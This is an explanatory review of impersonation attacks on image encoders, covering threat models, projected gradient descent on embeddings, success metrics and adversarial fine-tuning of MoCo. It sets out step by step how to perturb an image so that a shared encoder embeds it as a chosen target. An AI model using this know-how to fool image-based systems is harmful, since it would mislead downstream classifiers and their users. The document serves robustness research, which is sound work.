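# Impersonation attacks on image embeddings, and whether their perturbations look meaningful

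## Image encoders and the threat of impersonation

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. This list is called an embedding, or in many papers a "representation". An impersonation attack makes a small change to one image (the source image) to bring its embedding close to that of a different, chosen image (the target image). In the standard example, the source is a cat and the target is a dog. The attacker wants a picture that people still see as a cat but that a program using only the embedding treats as a dog.

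### Embeddings and the distance between them

An embedding can contain thousands of numbers. Gemini Embedding 2, Google's online encoder, produces 3,072 by default, according to The Decoder's *Google unifies text, image, video, and audio in a single vector space* (2026). Training arranges embeddings so that inputs with similar content are close together. Clubic's *Mistral ouvre Clipstral, une IA capable de retrouver photos et vidéos* (2026) gives an everyday example using Clipstral, an encoder that the French company Mistral released on 30 November 2026. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing it should get similar embeddings, so a search program can find the photograph from the sentence even if the file name is only a camera's serial number.

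Two common measures of how close embeddings are to each other are Euclidean distance and cosine similarity. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two embeddings, calculated by squaring the differences between their corresponding numbers, adding the squares and taking the square root. Cosine similarity compares their directions. It multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides by the length of each list (its Euclidean distance from zero). The result is 1 when the embeddings point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The two measures can disagree. The embeddings (3, 4) and (6, 8) are 5 apart in Euclidean distance, but their cosine similarity is 1 because they differ only in length. If a program first scales every embedding to length 1, the measures agree, because the squared Euclidean distance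 then equals 2 minus twice the cosine similarity.

Neither measure has a natural cut-off. Some regions of an encoder's space are more crowded than others, so the same gap can be large in one place and trivial in another. Programs that must give a yes-or-no answer therefore use a threshold set from data. In face matching, for example, *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) treats two embeddings as the same person when their cosine similarity passes a threshold. That threshold is set at a false-accept rate of 1 in 1,000, meaning that 1 in 1,000 pairs of different people would pass by mistake.

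### Why so many programs share one encoder

Training a strong encoder is expensive, and most users have neither the images nor the computers for it. Meta released the encoder described in *DINOv3* (2025) under a commercial licence. It was trained on 1.7 billion images without human labels, and its largest version has 7 billion parameters. Users can leave the encoder frozen, with its weights unchanged, and train only a small program on top. One pass of an image through the encoder can then serve several tasks. The World Resources Institute, an environmental research organisation, uses DINOv3 to find tree loss in satellite images, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses its predecessor, DINOv2, in exploration robots for Mars. Another main use of frozen encoders, as *LeVLJEPA* (2026) notes, is as the front end of a vision-language model, a system that answers questions about images. A small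 trained component converts the encoder's output into input for the language model.

The simplest program to put on top of an encoder is a linear probe. For each class, it holds one weight per number in the embedding. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds the results to get a score for the class, and picks the class with the highest score. Researchers often use linear probes to judge an encoder because the accuracy of such a simple classifier depends almost entirely on the quality of the embeddings.

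Programs that share an encoder also share its weaknesses. If the encoder gives two images the same embedding, no program that reads only the embedding can tell them apart.

### The threat model

Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, built a threat model (a description of what an attacker can access and wants to achieve) on this dependence. Suppose a company runs a private classifier of cats and dogs on top of a public encoder. The attacker has the whole encoder, so they can run any image through it and compute its gradients, which show how a slight change to each pixel value would move the embedding. They have no access to the classifier, but they have a picture of a dog. They compute the dog's embedding, adjust a cat picture in small steps until the encoder gives it nearly the same embedding, and submit the result, which the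 classifier labels "dog".

An attack can fool a linear probe without matching the target embedding exactly. Suppose the probe scores the target image higher for "dog" than for "cat" by a margin m. Moving the embedding by a distance d can shrink that margin by at most d times the length of the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. If this product is less than m, the probe still scores "dog" above "cat". The attacker knows neither m nor the weights and so can't tell how small d must be, which makes it sensible to get d as small as possible.

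Petrov and Kwiatkowska tested the idea on Asirra, a collection of 25,000 pictures, half of cats and half of dogs. For each encoder, they kept only the pictures that a linear probe classified correctly, and paired cats with dogs. They then altered each picture to impersonate the other in its pair. They computed these changes without using the probe, then had it classify the altered images.

The attack requires gradients, so this threat model covers only encoders whose weights the attacker can obtain, such as DINOv3 and Clipstral. It excludes online services that return only embeddings, at least for the attack in this form.

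Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the same threat model in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack*. Their attacker downloads a public encoder, does not know what task its users apply it to, and picks a "threat image" whose embedding every altered picture must match. They present this as the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders, which seems to overlook the 2022 work. Their method differs from that work because they train a second network, a generator, to produce a perturbation tailored to each picture.

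They tested the attack on ten small encoders, all trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny photographs. With a generator also trained on CIFAR-10, practically every altered CIFAR-10 picture received the threat image's class. On a set of animal photographs, an average of 61% did, ranging from 21% to 98% depending on the encoder. The generator probably caused much of that drop, because training it on the animal photographs raised the average to 98%. The private classifier therefore gave little protection once the attacker had suitable pictures for training the generator.

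### Related attacks

An untargeted attack pushes an image's embedding away from its original position, but not towards any particular target. *Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* (2024) defines it as finding the permitted change to the image that moves the embedding farthest in Euclidean distance. A classifier that uses the embedding will probably make a mistake, but the attacker cannot choose which one. Much of the work on defending public encoders addresses this weaker attacker. For instance, *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) considers a defender who could not influence the encoder's original training but can freely retrain the downloaded copy, and who wants predictions to stay the same under untargeted attack.

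That kind of attack is enough to make a system unreliable, but it has no target image, so a viewer has nothing specific to look for in the altered picture.

The older and better-known attack targets the label assigned by a known classifier. The attacker computes gradients through the classifier and changes the picture until "dog" has the highest score. This doesn't require a picture of a dog, and any pattern that raises the score works. The attacker has to know the classifier and its list of classes. Matching an embedding requires knowing neither, and it puts every program that uses the same embedding at risk.

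In face recognition, the word "impersonation" has a related but separate history. *Measurement-driven Security Analysis of Imperceptible Impersonation Attacks* (Li, Khalil and colleagues, 2020) contrasts it with "dodging". A dodging attacker wants the system to mistake their face for anyone else's, for instance to evade surveillance, while an impersonating attacker wants it to see one chosen victim, for instance to open a door with a smart lock. The goal is the same as in the cat and dog case, but in that study the attacker targeted the label of a known classifier. They had the full network, which sorted faces into 2,622 celebrities, and raised the score of the victim's name.

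Li and colleagues found that an arbitrary person could not easily impersonate an arbitrary victim by making an invisible change to a photograph. Skin colour, gender and age all affected how large the change had to be. A photograph of the novelist Michael Crichton needed only a small change to pass as the actor A.J. Buckley, but a noticeable one to pass as the actor Boris Kodjoe. So even for a network that had not been hardened against attack, the size of the change needed depended partly on how the two original faces looked.

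### The perturbation budget

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original. Its budget, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. A colour image holds three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Image files usually store each as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1. Petrov and Kwiatkowska used budgets of 0.05 and 0.10, or 12.75 and 25.5 on the 0-to-255 scale. Under the smaller budget, a value of 120 can change to anything from 107.25 to 132.75.

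Other studies use different perturbation budgets. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, 2026) used 4/255, 16/255 and 64/255, or roughly 0.016, 0.063 and 0.25. A budget of 0.05 is a little below the middle setting, and 0.10 is between the middle and largest. Results at different budgets are hard to compare directly, because a larger budget gives the attacker more room both to move the embedding and to draw something recognizable.

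The perturbation budget limits how much each value can change, but not the pattern of the changes. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and all of them can change by the full amount at once. An attacker could use these changes to add fine speckle or to darken one region into the shape of an ear.

A budget of 0.05 also doesn't guarantee that the change is invisible. Li and colleagues measured perturbations by root mean square error, a kind of average over all pixel values, and judged noisy pixels easy to identify once the error passed 2 on the 0 to 255 scale. A perturbation that used the whole 0.05 budget everywhere would reach 12.75. Li and colleagues used pictures of faces and the comparison is rough, but a viewer may well notice something wrong with an image attacked at these budgets.

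### Two meanings of "semantic"

Here, a perturbation is semantic if a viewer can see features of the target in it, and noise-like if it resembles random speckle. Both terms describe appearance. A noise-like perturbation is not random, because the attacker computed it from the encoder's gradients to move the embedding in a chosen direction. A perturbation may also fit neither term, for example if it consists of smooth blotches that resemble neither speckle nor the target.

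Petrov and Kwiatkowska drew the distinction by looking at examples. Their perturbations against ordinary encoders looked like noise. They then applied adversarial fine-tuning, which continues an encoder's training on images that are attacked during that training. The perturbations against the fine-tuned versions of one encoder, MoCo v2, looked more "semantic" and in some cases resembled features of the target's class.

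Other authors use "semantic attack" to mean nearly the opposite. *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition* (Pérez, Alfarra et al., 2022) edits a face's pose, age, gender, smile and eyeglasses while trying to keep the person the same. It uses StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic faces from a list of numbers, and moves that list a limited distance along directions that correspond to the five attributes. In the paper's illustration, a slightly changed Alice still looks very much like Alice, but her new embedding may match a woman called Becky better than the original Alice. Such an edit can change many pixels by far more than the budgets above allow. In that paper, "semantic" refers to the attributes the attacker edits, and the subject is supposed to stay the same person, whereas a perturbation in an impersonation attack on an encoder counts as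 semantic to the extent that a different subject begins to show.

This difference affects whether the encoder is wrong when the embedding moves. If the image still shows Alice, a system that matches her with Becky has made an error. In their threat model, Petrov and Kwiatkowska similarly assume a perturbation budget small enough that the altered image means the same to a viewer as the original. Under that assumption, an encoder that places an altered cat image near a dog image has confused two different things. But some of the altered images from their fine-tuned encoders put the assumption in doubt. If the cat image has acquired part of a dog's face, an embedding closer to the dog's is at least partly correct.

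We cannot tell from the attacked encoder's own score whether the encoder failed on the cat image that now has a dog's embedding, or whether that image now shows something of the dog. Yang and Zhou, who steer images towards a written description where Petrov and Kwiatkowska use a second image, point out that the attack raises this score directly, whether or not any other model can recognise the target. Their study distinguishes a match in the attacked encoder from recognition by an independent model, which the match does not guarantee, and from recognition by people, which neither guarantees.

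## How an image is moved towards another image's embedding, and how success is scored

### The objective

Let f be the encoder, x the source image and t the target image. The perturbation δ is a list with one entry for each pixel value. The attacker looks for the δ that will

minimise d(f(x + δ), f(t)), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

where d is a distance between embeddings, usually the Euclidean one. The target enters only through its embedding, which the attacker computes once and then holds fixed.

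*Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations* (Sabour, Cao and colleagues, 2016), first posted in November 2015, introduced this objective. Earlier attacks had tried to make a classifier give the wrong label. Sabour and colleagues wanted to know whether a small change to an image could also make a network's internal numbers match those of an unrelated picture, which they called the "guide". They worked mainly with Caffenet, a classifier for the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet photo collection, and treated the 4,096 numbers in one of its last layers as the embedding. Each pixel value could change by at most 10 on the 0-to-255 scale.

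They tried this on 100 random pairs of photographs. None of the altered images were still classified as the source's class, and 95% were classified as the guide's, although the objective did not include class. With other networks, between 97% and 100% were classified as the guide's class. On average, the embedding's distance to the guide's fell to 12% of the original under a budget of 10, compared with 32% under a budget of 5 and 5% under a budget of 25. In 71% of cases, the altered image and the guide had exactly the same three nearest neighbours among the training images of the guide's class.

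Sabour and colleagues never saw a trace of the guide in an altered natural photograph. But with some low-resolution pictures and hand-written digits, the attack failed until they raised the perturbation budget so far that traces of the guide became visible.

They also repeated the attack on untrained copies of Caffenet with random weights. With one type of random weights, the attack got as close as it did on the trained network (12% of the distance remaining under a budget of 10), and with another it was somewhat less successful (26%). The attack therefore doesn't require a network trained on photographs, and they suspected that the network's structure was responsible. When they showed the altered images to networks other than the one they had attacked, those networks misclassified 54% of the images on average, but usually not as the guide's class. An attacker who wants a particular impersonation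 therefore has good reason to obtain the encoder that the victim uses.

### From a slow optimiser to repeated small steps

Sabour and colleagues solved the problem with L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates the curvature of the objective from earlier gradients. Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, considered L-BFGS too computationally demanding and proposed a simpler loop. LOTS (layerwise origin-target synthesis) computes how the squared distance to the target embedding changes with each pixel value. It divides this gradient by its largest entry, so that the most influential pixel value changes by one level on the 0-to-255 scale and all others by less. It then subtracts the result from the picture and repeats. The loop keeps a working copy with fractional pixel values but tests a rounded version, so an ordinary image file can store the final picture.

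LOTS has no ε, the limit that Sabour and colleagues set beforehand on the size of the perturbation. It stops when the embedding is close enough to the target, or after 500 steps if it hasn't got that close. The size of the perturbation is measured afterwards.

Rozsa and colleagues tested LOTS on face recognition with a network trained to recognize 2,622 celebrities. They tried to make each of twelve people, six of whom the network had not been trained to recognize, pass as every celebrity, which makes more than 31,000 attempts per system. Two of the systems compared a face's embedding with the celebrity's template, which is the average embedding of up to 50 photographs. One used Euclidean distance and the other used cosine distance, and every attempt against them succeeded. About 98% of attempts succeeded against the network's own classifier, with slightly more visible perturbations. Rozsa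 and colleagues concluded that systems built on embeddings are easier to attack than complete classifiers.

That comparison is not quite even, because the systems use different criteria to accept a face. The distance thresholds accept 1 in 1,000 wrong pairs, so an unaltered photograph compared against 2,621 wrong templates already matches between two and three strangers on average. To fool the classifier, the attacker has to make one celebrity score higher than all the others. Some of the difference may come from the loose threshold rather than from a special weakness of embeddings.

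Attacks soon combined fixed budgets with repeated steps. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) documents a software collection of attacks that includes a fast version of Sabour's. In this version, the attacker sets the budget, the step size, the number of steps and the layer whose numbers they want to match.

The objective has hardly changed since. Lei and colleagues require the distance to fall below a small constant η. *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) applies the objective to the encoder of a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop so that a program can plan actions. The attacker renders a copy of the scene with only one block shifted or rotated and uses that copy's embedding as the target. If the attack works, the planner uses the wrong position for that block but the correct positions for everything else.

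### Projected gradient descent on embeddings

Petrov and Kwiatkowska used projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack on classifiers, and replaced the classifier's loss with the distance between embeddings. Write x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on for the successive versions of the picture. The attack is

x₀ = clip(x + u), where each entry of u is a random number between −ε and ε,

xₖ₊₁ = clip(Π(xₖ − α · sign(∇d(f(xₖ), f(t))))).

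The attack begins with a random start, which shifts each pixel value by its own random amount within the budget. An untargeted attack needs some such shift because the distance between a picture's embedding and itself is zero, with no gradient to follow. A targeted attack could start from the source itself, but random starts let the attacker run it several times and keep the best result.

The attack then computes the gradient ∇d, which holds one number per pixel value. The number is positive if raising that value would move the embedding away from the target, and negative if it would bring the embedding closer. The attack uses only the sign, changing every value by the same step α in the direction that brings the embedding closer, whereas LOTS changes influential pixel values more than others. The squared distance used by Sabour and colleagues and the plain distance used by Petrov and Kwiatkowska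 therefore lead to the same step, because their gradients have different lengths but identical signs.

If the step moves a pixel value outside the budget, the projection Π returns it to the nearest permitted value. Finally, clipping keeps every value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), the valid range for a pixel.

Suppose a source pixel has a value of 0.50, the budget is 0.05 and the step is 0.01. If the random start moves the value to 0.53 and the gradient stays positive, each step lowers it by 0.01, and it reaches 0.45 after eight steps. A ninth step would take it to 0.44, but the projection returns it to 0.45, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. For a nearly black pixel with a value of 0.02, the budget alone would allow values from −0.03 to 0.07, but clipping limits the range to 0 to 0.07.

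The parts of this procedure come from different papers. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) proposed the sign step as a single move of size ε. Sabour and colleagues tried a one-step version for embeddings in their appendix, but the resulting embeddings fitted in less well among the guide's neighbours than those from the full optimisation. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) repeated the sign step with a smaller step size, α, and clipped the result to stay within the budget each time.

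Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) then argued in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that PGD with random starts is the best attack that uses gradients alone. They ran it from 100,000 starting points around individual images. The runs ended in different places but with very similar losses, which suggested that further searching would gain little. However, they were maximising a classifier's loss, so their result does not show the same for the distance between two embeddings.

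Petrov and Kwiatkowska's formula has no rounding step. Many of their experiments used α = 0.001, or about a quarter of one level on the 0-to-255 scale. An attacker who had to submit an ordinary image file would lose some of that precision. *Spoofing the Latent State* requires the attack to produce whole-number pixel values, as LOTS did in 2016.

### Why a small budget is enough

A change of 0.05 per pixel value can be enough to give an image of a cat the embedding of a dog, and Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model to explain why. In a simple example, an encoder's embedding is a single number, f(x) = w·x, which is the sum of the pixel values after each is multiplied by a weight. A 224 by 224 image has n = 150,528 values. Every weight in the example has the same size, 1/√n or about 0.0026, but some are positive and some are negative.

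The attacker raises each value that has a positive weight by 0.05 and lowers each value that has a negative weight by 0.05. All 150,528 products now push the output the same way, and it rises by

0.05 × n × (1/√n) = 0.05 × √n ≈ 0.05 × 388 ≈ 19.4.

Suppose instead that the attacker chooses the direction of each change by tossing a coin. The pushes mostly cancel. The average effect is zero, and its typical size (the standard deviation) is only

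0.05 × √(n × 1/n) = 0.05.

The adversarial perturbation and the random one both change every pixel value by exactly 0.05, and both may look like speckle to a viewer. But the adversarial one moves the encoder's output 388 times as far as the random one typically does, so testing an encoder with random noise is a poor way to predict how well it will resist an attacker.

Whether 19.4 is large depends on how far apart the two pictures' outputs were to begin with. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to what the pictures show, the outputs for two pictures typically differ by less than 1, because no pixel value can differ by more than 1. To close a gap of 1, the attacker has to change each pixel value by 1/388, or two-thirds of a level on the 0-to-255 scale. The budgets in these experiments are about 20 to 40 times as large.

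Real encoders are harder to attack than the example for two reasons. First, an embedding contains thousands of numbers, and a change that suits one of them may not suit the rest. Goodfellow and colleagues noted the same difficulty for classifiers with several classes, where a single perturbation can rarely line up with the weights of every class. Second, encoders are not linear, so the best direction changes as the picture does. To measure how much this matters, Sabour and colleagues replaced the network with its linear approximation around the source image and computed the best perturbation for that approximation. This perturbation never reduced the distance to the target embedding below 80% of the original, while the full attack reduced it to half or less.

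The way tiny changes add up probably explains how an attacker can move an image's embedding far within a small perturbation budget, but it does not by itself explain how the embedding gets so close to the target. To get that close, the attacker must recompute the gradient repeatedly, so the number and size of the steps matter.

### When the number of steps is the real limit

After k steps of size α, a pixel value can be at most k × α from where it started. If that is less than the budget, the attack may end before the pixel reaches the edge of the budget. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* accounts for this when setting the number of steps. For a budget of 16 levels, its rule gives 20 steps, which is enough to reach the edge in steps of one level. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) instead sets the step size to α = 0.25ε, so a pixel can move from its source value to the edge in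 four steps and from one edge to the other in eight.

The table compares the farthest a pixel value can move with the full width of the permitted range, which is 2ε because a value can go up or down by up to ε.

| Experiment | Budget ε | Steps × step size | Farthest travel | Width of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, handwritten digits | 0.30 | 40 × 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 (training) | 8 levels | 7 × 2 levels | 14 levels | 16 levels |
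| *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, final test | ε | 20 × 0.25ε | 5ε | 2ε |
| Petrov and Kwiatkowska, distances | 0.05 | 50 × 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Petrov and Kwiatkowska, distances | 0.10 | 50 × 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Petrov and Kwiatkowska, pictured samples | 0.10 | 50 × 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

In Petrov and Kwiatkowska's distance measurements, a pixel value could thus move by at most 0.05 in 50 steps, whether the budget was 0.05 or 0.10. A value that started in the middle of the range could just reach the edge of the smaller budget, but only get halfway to the edge of the larger one. They also report results after 5 and 10 steps, when a value could have moved by at most 0.005 and 0.01 respectively.

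The random start complicates this a little, because a larger budget also spreads the starting values more widely. If the helpful direction for each pixel value stays the same during all 50 steps, and we ignore clipping, the values end up an average of 0.0375 from the source in that direction under the budget of 0.05, and 0.0438 under the budget of 0.10. Doubling the budget increases the average shift by about 17%. With enough steps, the shift would have doubled from 0.05 to 0.10.

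The measured results fit this arithmetic. For MoCo v2 without adversarial fine-tuning, 20.5% of the distance to the target remained after 50 steps under the smaller budget and 21.9% under the larger. For ResNet50, an encoder taken from an ordinary trained classifier, the figures were 27.4% and 27.9%. Across the seven ordinary encoders in the main comparison, the percentage remaining never differed by more than three points between the two budgets.

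For all seven, the larger budget also left slightly more distance. A perfect attack would never do worse with a larger budget, because it could still use any perturbation that fits the smaller one. The result is probably due to the random start, which adds more noise under the larger budget than 50 short steps can undo. The larger budget did help with the fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2, but only by three or four points.

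The experiment did not let the attacker use the extra perturbation allowed at 0.10, so the similar results at 0.05 and 0.10 don't show that encoders are about equally vulnerable at both. The remaining distances show only how close the attack got in 50 short steps, and an attacker who took more steps might get closer. Sabour and colleagues allowed up to 500 iterations in some of their tests.

Taking more steps can strengthen an attack even when the steps are already large enough to reach the full budget. When Mądry and colleagues increased the number of steps from 7 to 20 against a hardened classifier on CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 50.0% to 45.8%. The number of steps may also have limited Yang and Zhou's main attack, which took 20 steps with an optimiser that usually moves a value by about 0.01 per step. That adds up to roughly 0.2, a little short of their largest budget of 0.25.

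### Scores based on distance

Distances between embeddings have no natural cut-off, so researchers have devised several scores for these attacks. Below, a and b are the embeddings of two unaltered images, a′ is the first image's embedding after an attack towards the second, and b′ is the second image's embedding after an attack towards the first.

**Remaining distance.** The plainest score is the distance that is left, as a share of the distance at the outset:

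d(a′, b) / d(a, b).

A ratio of 1 means no progress and 0 means a perfect match. Sabour and colleagues used this ratio, and Petrov and Kwiatkowska report it as "relative quantile", although it is not a quantile. Below 0.5, the altered image's embedding is certain to be closer to the target than to the original embedding, because it must have moved more than half the distance between the two and has less than half left to go.

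The ratio is easy to compare across encoders whose embeddings differ in scale, but it doesn't measure how crowded the space around the target is. When a fifth of the distance remains, the altered image might be the target's nearest neighbour, or thousands of other images might be closer. Petrov and Kwiatkowska also give the median over 1,000 images, which doesn't show how well the attack does on the easiest pairs. Those pairs would matter most to an attacker who is free to choose the pair.

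Cosine similarity needs even more care, because a high value after an attack means little without the value from before it. In their results for MAE, an encoder that learns by filling in hidden parts of pictures, the median cosine similarity between the attacked images and their targets was 0.99 after only five steps under the smaller budget. Yet 81% of the Euclidean distance remained. If the embeddings are of similar length, their cosine similarity must already have been about 0.98 before the attack.

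One way to allow for crowding is to rank the intended target against other candidates. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) sorts many candidate targets by their similarity to the altered image and records the position of the intended one. Its success rate "at k" is the share of intended targets that rank in the top k. This is close to what a search program does, so the score has a practical meaning. The score also depends on the collection, because it is easier to pick out one dog from a thousand unrelated objects than from a thousand dogs.

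**Overlap risk.** Petrov and Kwiatkowska's own answer to crowding is to attack both images of a pair towards each other and check whether they pass. Overlap occurs if

d(a, b′) < d(a, a′).

The overlap risk is the share of random pairs in which the impostor ends up closer to the first image's original embedding than the altered version of the first image does.

Suppose embeddings lie on a line, with the cat at 0 and the dog at 10. The attack moves the dog to 3 and the cat to 4. The altered dog is closer to the cat's original position than the altered cat is, so the two overlap. If the attack had moved the dog only to 7 and the cat only to 2, they would not overlap.

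If the remaining-distance ratios for the two attacks add up to less than 1, overlap is certain. In the example, the dog has 3/10 of the distance left and the cat 6/10, so the sum is 0.9. When the sum is above 1 and embeddings have many dimensions, overlap may or may not occur, because an altered image can end up far from its original without moving straight towards the target.

The overlap risk requires no labels or threshold. Its main weakness is that it treats a narrow overlap the same as a complete exchange of places. It also measures random pairs, most of which have little in common, and assumes that both pictures are attacked, whereas the private classifier's threat model leaves the target picture untouched. Petrov and Kwiatkowska computed it with ten steps of 0.001, so no pixel value moved by more than 0.01 after the random start, although the nominal budget was 0.05. A low overlap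 risk in their tables is therefore evidence of resistance to a short attack.

**Adversarial margin.** To capture how large an overlap is, they divide the difference between the two distances by the original distance:

(d(a, b′) − d(a, a′)) / d(a, b).

The margin is negative exactly when overlap occurs, so the overlap risk is the share of pairs with a negative margin. In the example, the margin is (3 − 4)/10 = −0.1 in the first case and (7 − 2)/10 = 0.5 in the second. The reported median margin comes from the same ten-step attacks as the overlap risk, so it has the same limits in that respect. The margin also combines two movements, so a large value can mean that the impostor stayed far away or that the first image hardly moved, and a defender might want to know which.

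**Breakaway risk.** The untargeted counterpart asks how often an image strays so far that a random other image is closer. If a″ is the embedding after an untargeted attack and c is the embedding of another image from the collection, the risk is the probability that

d(a″, c) < d(a″, a).

Breakaway risk values are easy to misread because they look small. For MoCo v2 without fine-tuning, the risk was 0.254%, which in a collection of a million images would still put about 2,500 other images closer to the altered image than its original. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore also report how often the original remains the nearest neighbour, and for this encoder it never did. A high breakaway risk indicates only that an image can be moved away from its original.

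### The cat and dog test

The remaining score, the impersonation rate, comes from the Asirra test, in which a linear probe that played no part in the attack classifies the altered cats and dogs. Petrov and Kwiatkowska trained each encoder's probe on ImageNet and attacked only pictures that it classified correctly, so that no ordinary mistake could count as a successful attack. The score is the average of the two directions:

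½ × (share of attacked cats classified as dogs + share of attacked dogs classified as cats).

Averaging the two directions prevents an encoder from looking safe or unsafe merely because one kind of animal is easier to imitate. If 90% of the cats pass as dogs but only 50% of the dogs pass as cats, the rate is 70%. The average also hides the difference between the directions, which would matter to anyone who has to guard against one in particular.

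This score comes closest to what the attacker in the threat model wants, but it is also the crudest measure of what happened to the embedding. An image that barely crosses the probe's boundary counts as much as one that matches its target almost exactly, while an image that comes very close but stays on the wrong side counts as a failure. Another probe on the same encoder could draw the boundary elsewhere and give a different rate.

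The choice of classes also affects how easily an attack can succeed. When Sabour and colleagues found that 95% of their altered images took the guide's class, each image could have landed in any of 999 other classes. Cats and dogs are closely related, and a disturbed picture of one may well resemble the other more than it resembles a lorry. A probe trained on ImageNet also has no single class for either animal, since ImageNet includes over a hundred breeds of dog and only a few kinds of domestic cat. The description of the test does not specify how breeds are mapped to "cat" and "dog". If any breed counts as a dog, an altered cat picture can succeed without looking like its particular target.

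Each encoder has its own probe, so the set of correctly classified pictures differs between encoders. An encoder with a weak probe is tested on fewer pictures, and probably on the clearer ones. This may slightly favour it in a comparison, but the rates alone don't show whether it does.

Like the distance scores, the impersonation rate depends on the attacked encoder's embedding, so it does not measure whether an independent judge would recognise the target in the image.

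The settings for the tables of impersonation rates are partly unclear, because the appendix gives the number of steps but not the budget or step size. For the altered cats and dogs that Petrov and Kwiatkowska show, it gives a budget of 0.10 and 50 steps of 0.01. The distance measurements, as described above, used steps of 0.001, a tenth of that size.

The success rates suggest that they came from the larger step. Ten steps were enough for more than half of the attacks on the fine-tuned versions of MoCo v2 to succeed, whereas ten steps of 0.001 had left between 87% and 92% of the distance to the target. The two measurements used different images, so this comparison does not prove which step was used. Until someone checks the released code, it is safer not to treat the pictures as examples of the successful attacks counted in the tables. If the rates came from smaller steps or a smaller budget,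 the typical successful attack changed the image less than the pictures suggest.

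## How adversarial fine-tuning changes an encoder

The attacks described so far change the image but not the encoder. Adversarial fine-tuning changes the encoder's weights by training it further on attacked images, so that the same attacks move its embeddings less.

### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote this kind of training as one problem nested inside another. Let θ stand for the network's weights, x for a training image, y for its label and L for the loss, a number that is high when the network's answer is bad. The trainer looks for the θ that will

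minimise the average, over training images, of max L(θ, x + δ, y), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i.

The inner maximum is an attack that holds the weights fixed and searches for the permitted perturbation that raises the loss the most. The outer minimum is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on the attacked image. In practice the two alternate. For each batch, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD against the current weights, then updates the weights once on the attacked images. Each update changes the network slightly, so the trainer has to compute new attacks for the next batch.

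If the loss is small at the true inner maximum, it is small for every perturbation within the budget, so no permitted attack can do much harm. The guarantee depends on finding that maximum, which PGD only approximates.

The inner attack also adds a lot of computation to training, which is one reason to fine-tune an existing encoder rather than train a new one. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the image encoder of CLIP, a widely used pair of encoders for images and text. They went through ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training images twice, using ten attack steps per image each time. With one more pass per image for the weight update, that is about 26 million passes through the network. CLIP's original training took 12.8 billion (400 million images, 32 times each), so the fine-tuning took about 0.2% as many.

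The formula includes a label, which most encoders don't have, so methods for encoders replace L with a quantity computed from embeddings. These methods differ mainly in which quantity they use.

### Three recipes for MoCo

MoCo v2 learns without labels. It makes two randomly altered versions of each training picture, for example by cropping it in two ways. The embedding q of one version should be similar to the embedding k of the other, and unlike the embeddings n₁, n₂ and so on of other pictures, which MoCo keeps in a queue. The "contrastive" loss for one picture is

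−log [ exp(q·k/τ) / (exp(q·k/τ) + Σⱼ exp(q·nⱼ/τ)) ],

where τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar embeddings. The loss approaches zero when q is much more similar to k than to anything in the queue.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska kept this loss but added an attacked version of each picture to the batch, training on 2N pictures instead of N. They paired each attacked picture with its original's partner, the unattacked second version, so the encoder was still trained to map an attacked crop of a cat close to another crop of the same cat.

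Three copies of MoCo v2 were fine-tuned, one with a targeted attack, one with an untargeted attack, and one with an attack on the contrastive loss. The targeted attack is an impersonation attack whose target is a neighbouring picture in the batch. The attack on the contrastive loss raises the training loss by pushing the embedding q away from its partner and towards the pictures in the queue.

Only the attack on the contrastive loss fits the min-max formula exactly, because it raises the same loss that the weight update lowers. The other two attacks try to move the embedding a large distance, and the update then lowers the contrastive loss on the resulting image. The update does not use the target of a targeted attack.

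Adversarial fine-tuning continued training for 10 epochs (passes through ImageNet) after the original 200. The settings stayed the same, except that the batch size fell from 256 images to 192 to fit on four graphics cards. The training appendix does not give the maximum perturbation size for the training attacks, so it is unclear whether the later tests at 0.05 and 0.10 stayed within it.

The fine-tuned encoders were less accurate on ordinary pictures. The table gives the share of ImageNet test pictures that a linear probe classified correctly, first unaltered and then with their fine detail removed.

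| Attack used in fine-tuning | MoCo v2 | MoCo v2, detail removed | MoCo v3 | MoCo v3, detail removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 63.4% |
| Targeted | 60.2% | 58.6% | 67.9% | 64.2% |
| Untargeted | 59.9% | 58.2% | 66.5% | 63.3% |
| Contrastive loss | 57.2% | 55.4% | 65.3% | 62.6% |

Adversarial fine-tuning lowered MoCo v2's accuracy by between 7 and 10 points. The fine-tuned versions also made less use of fine detail. When that detail was removed, the original MoCo v2 lost about 5 points, but the fine-tuned versions lost less than 2. Their lower accuracy doesn't fully explain the smaller drop, because PixPro, an ordinary encoder with an accuracy of 58.0%, lost 8 points.

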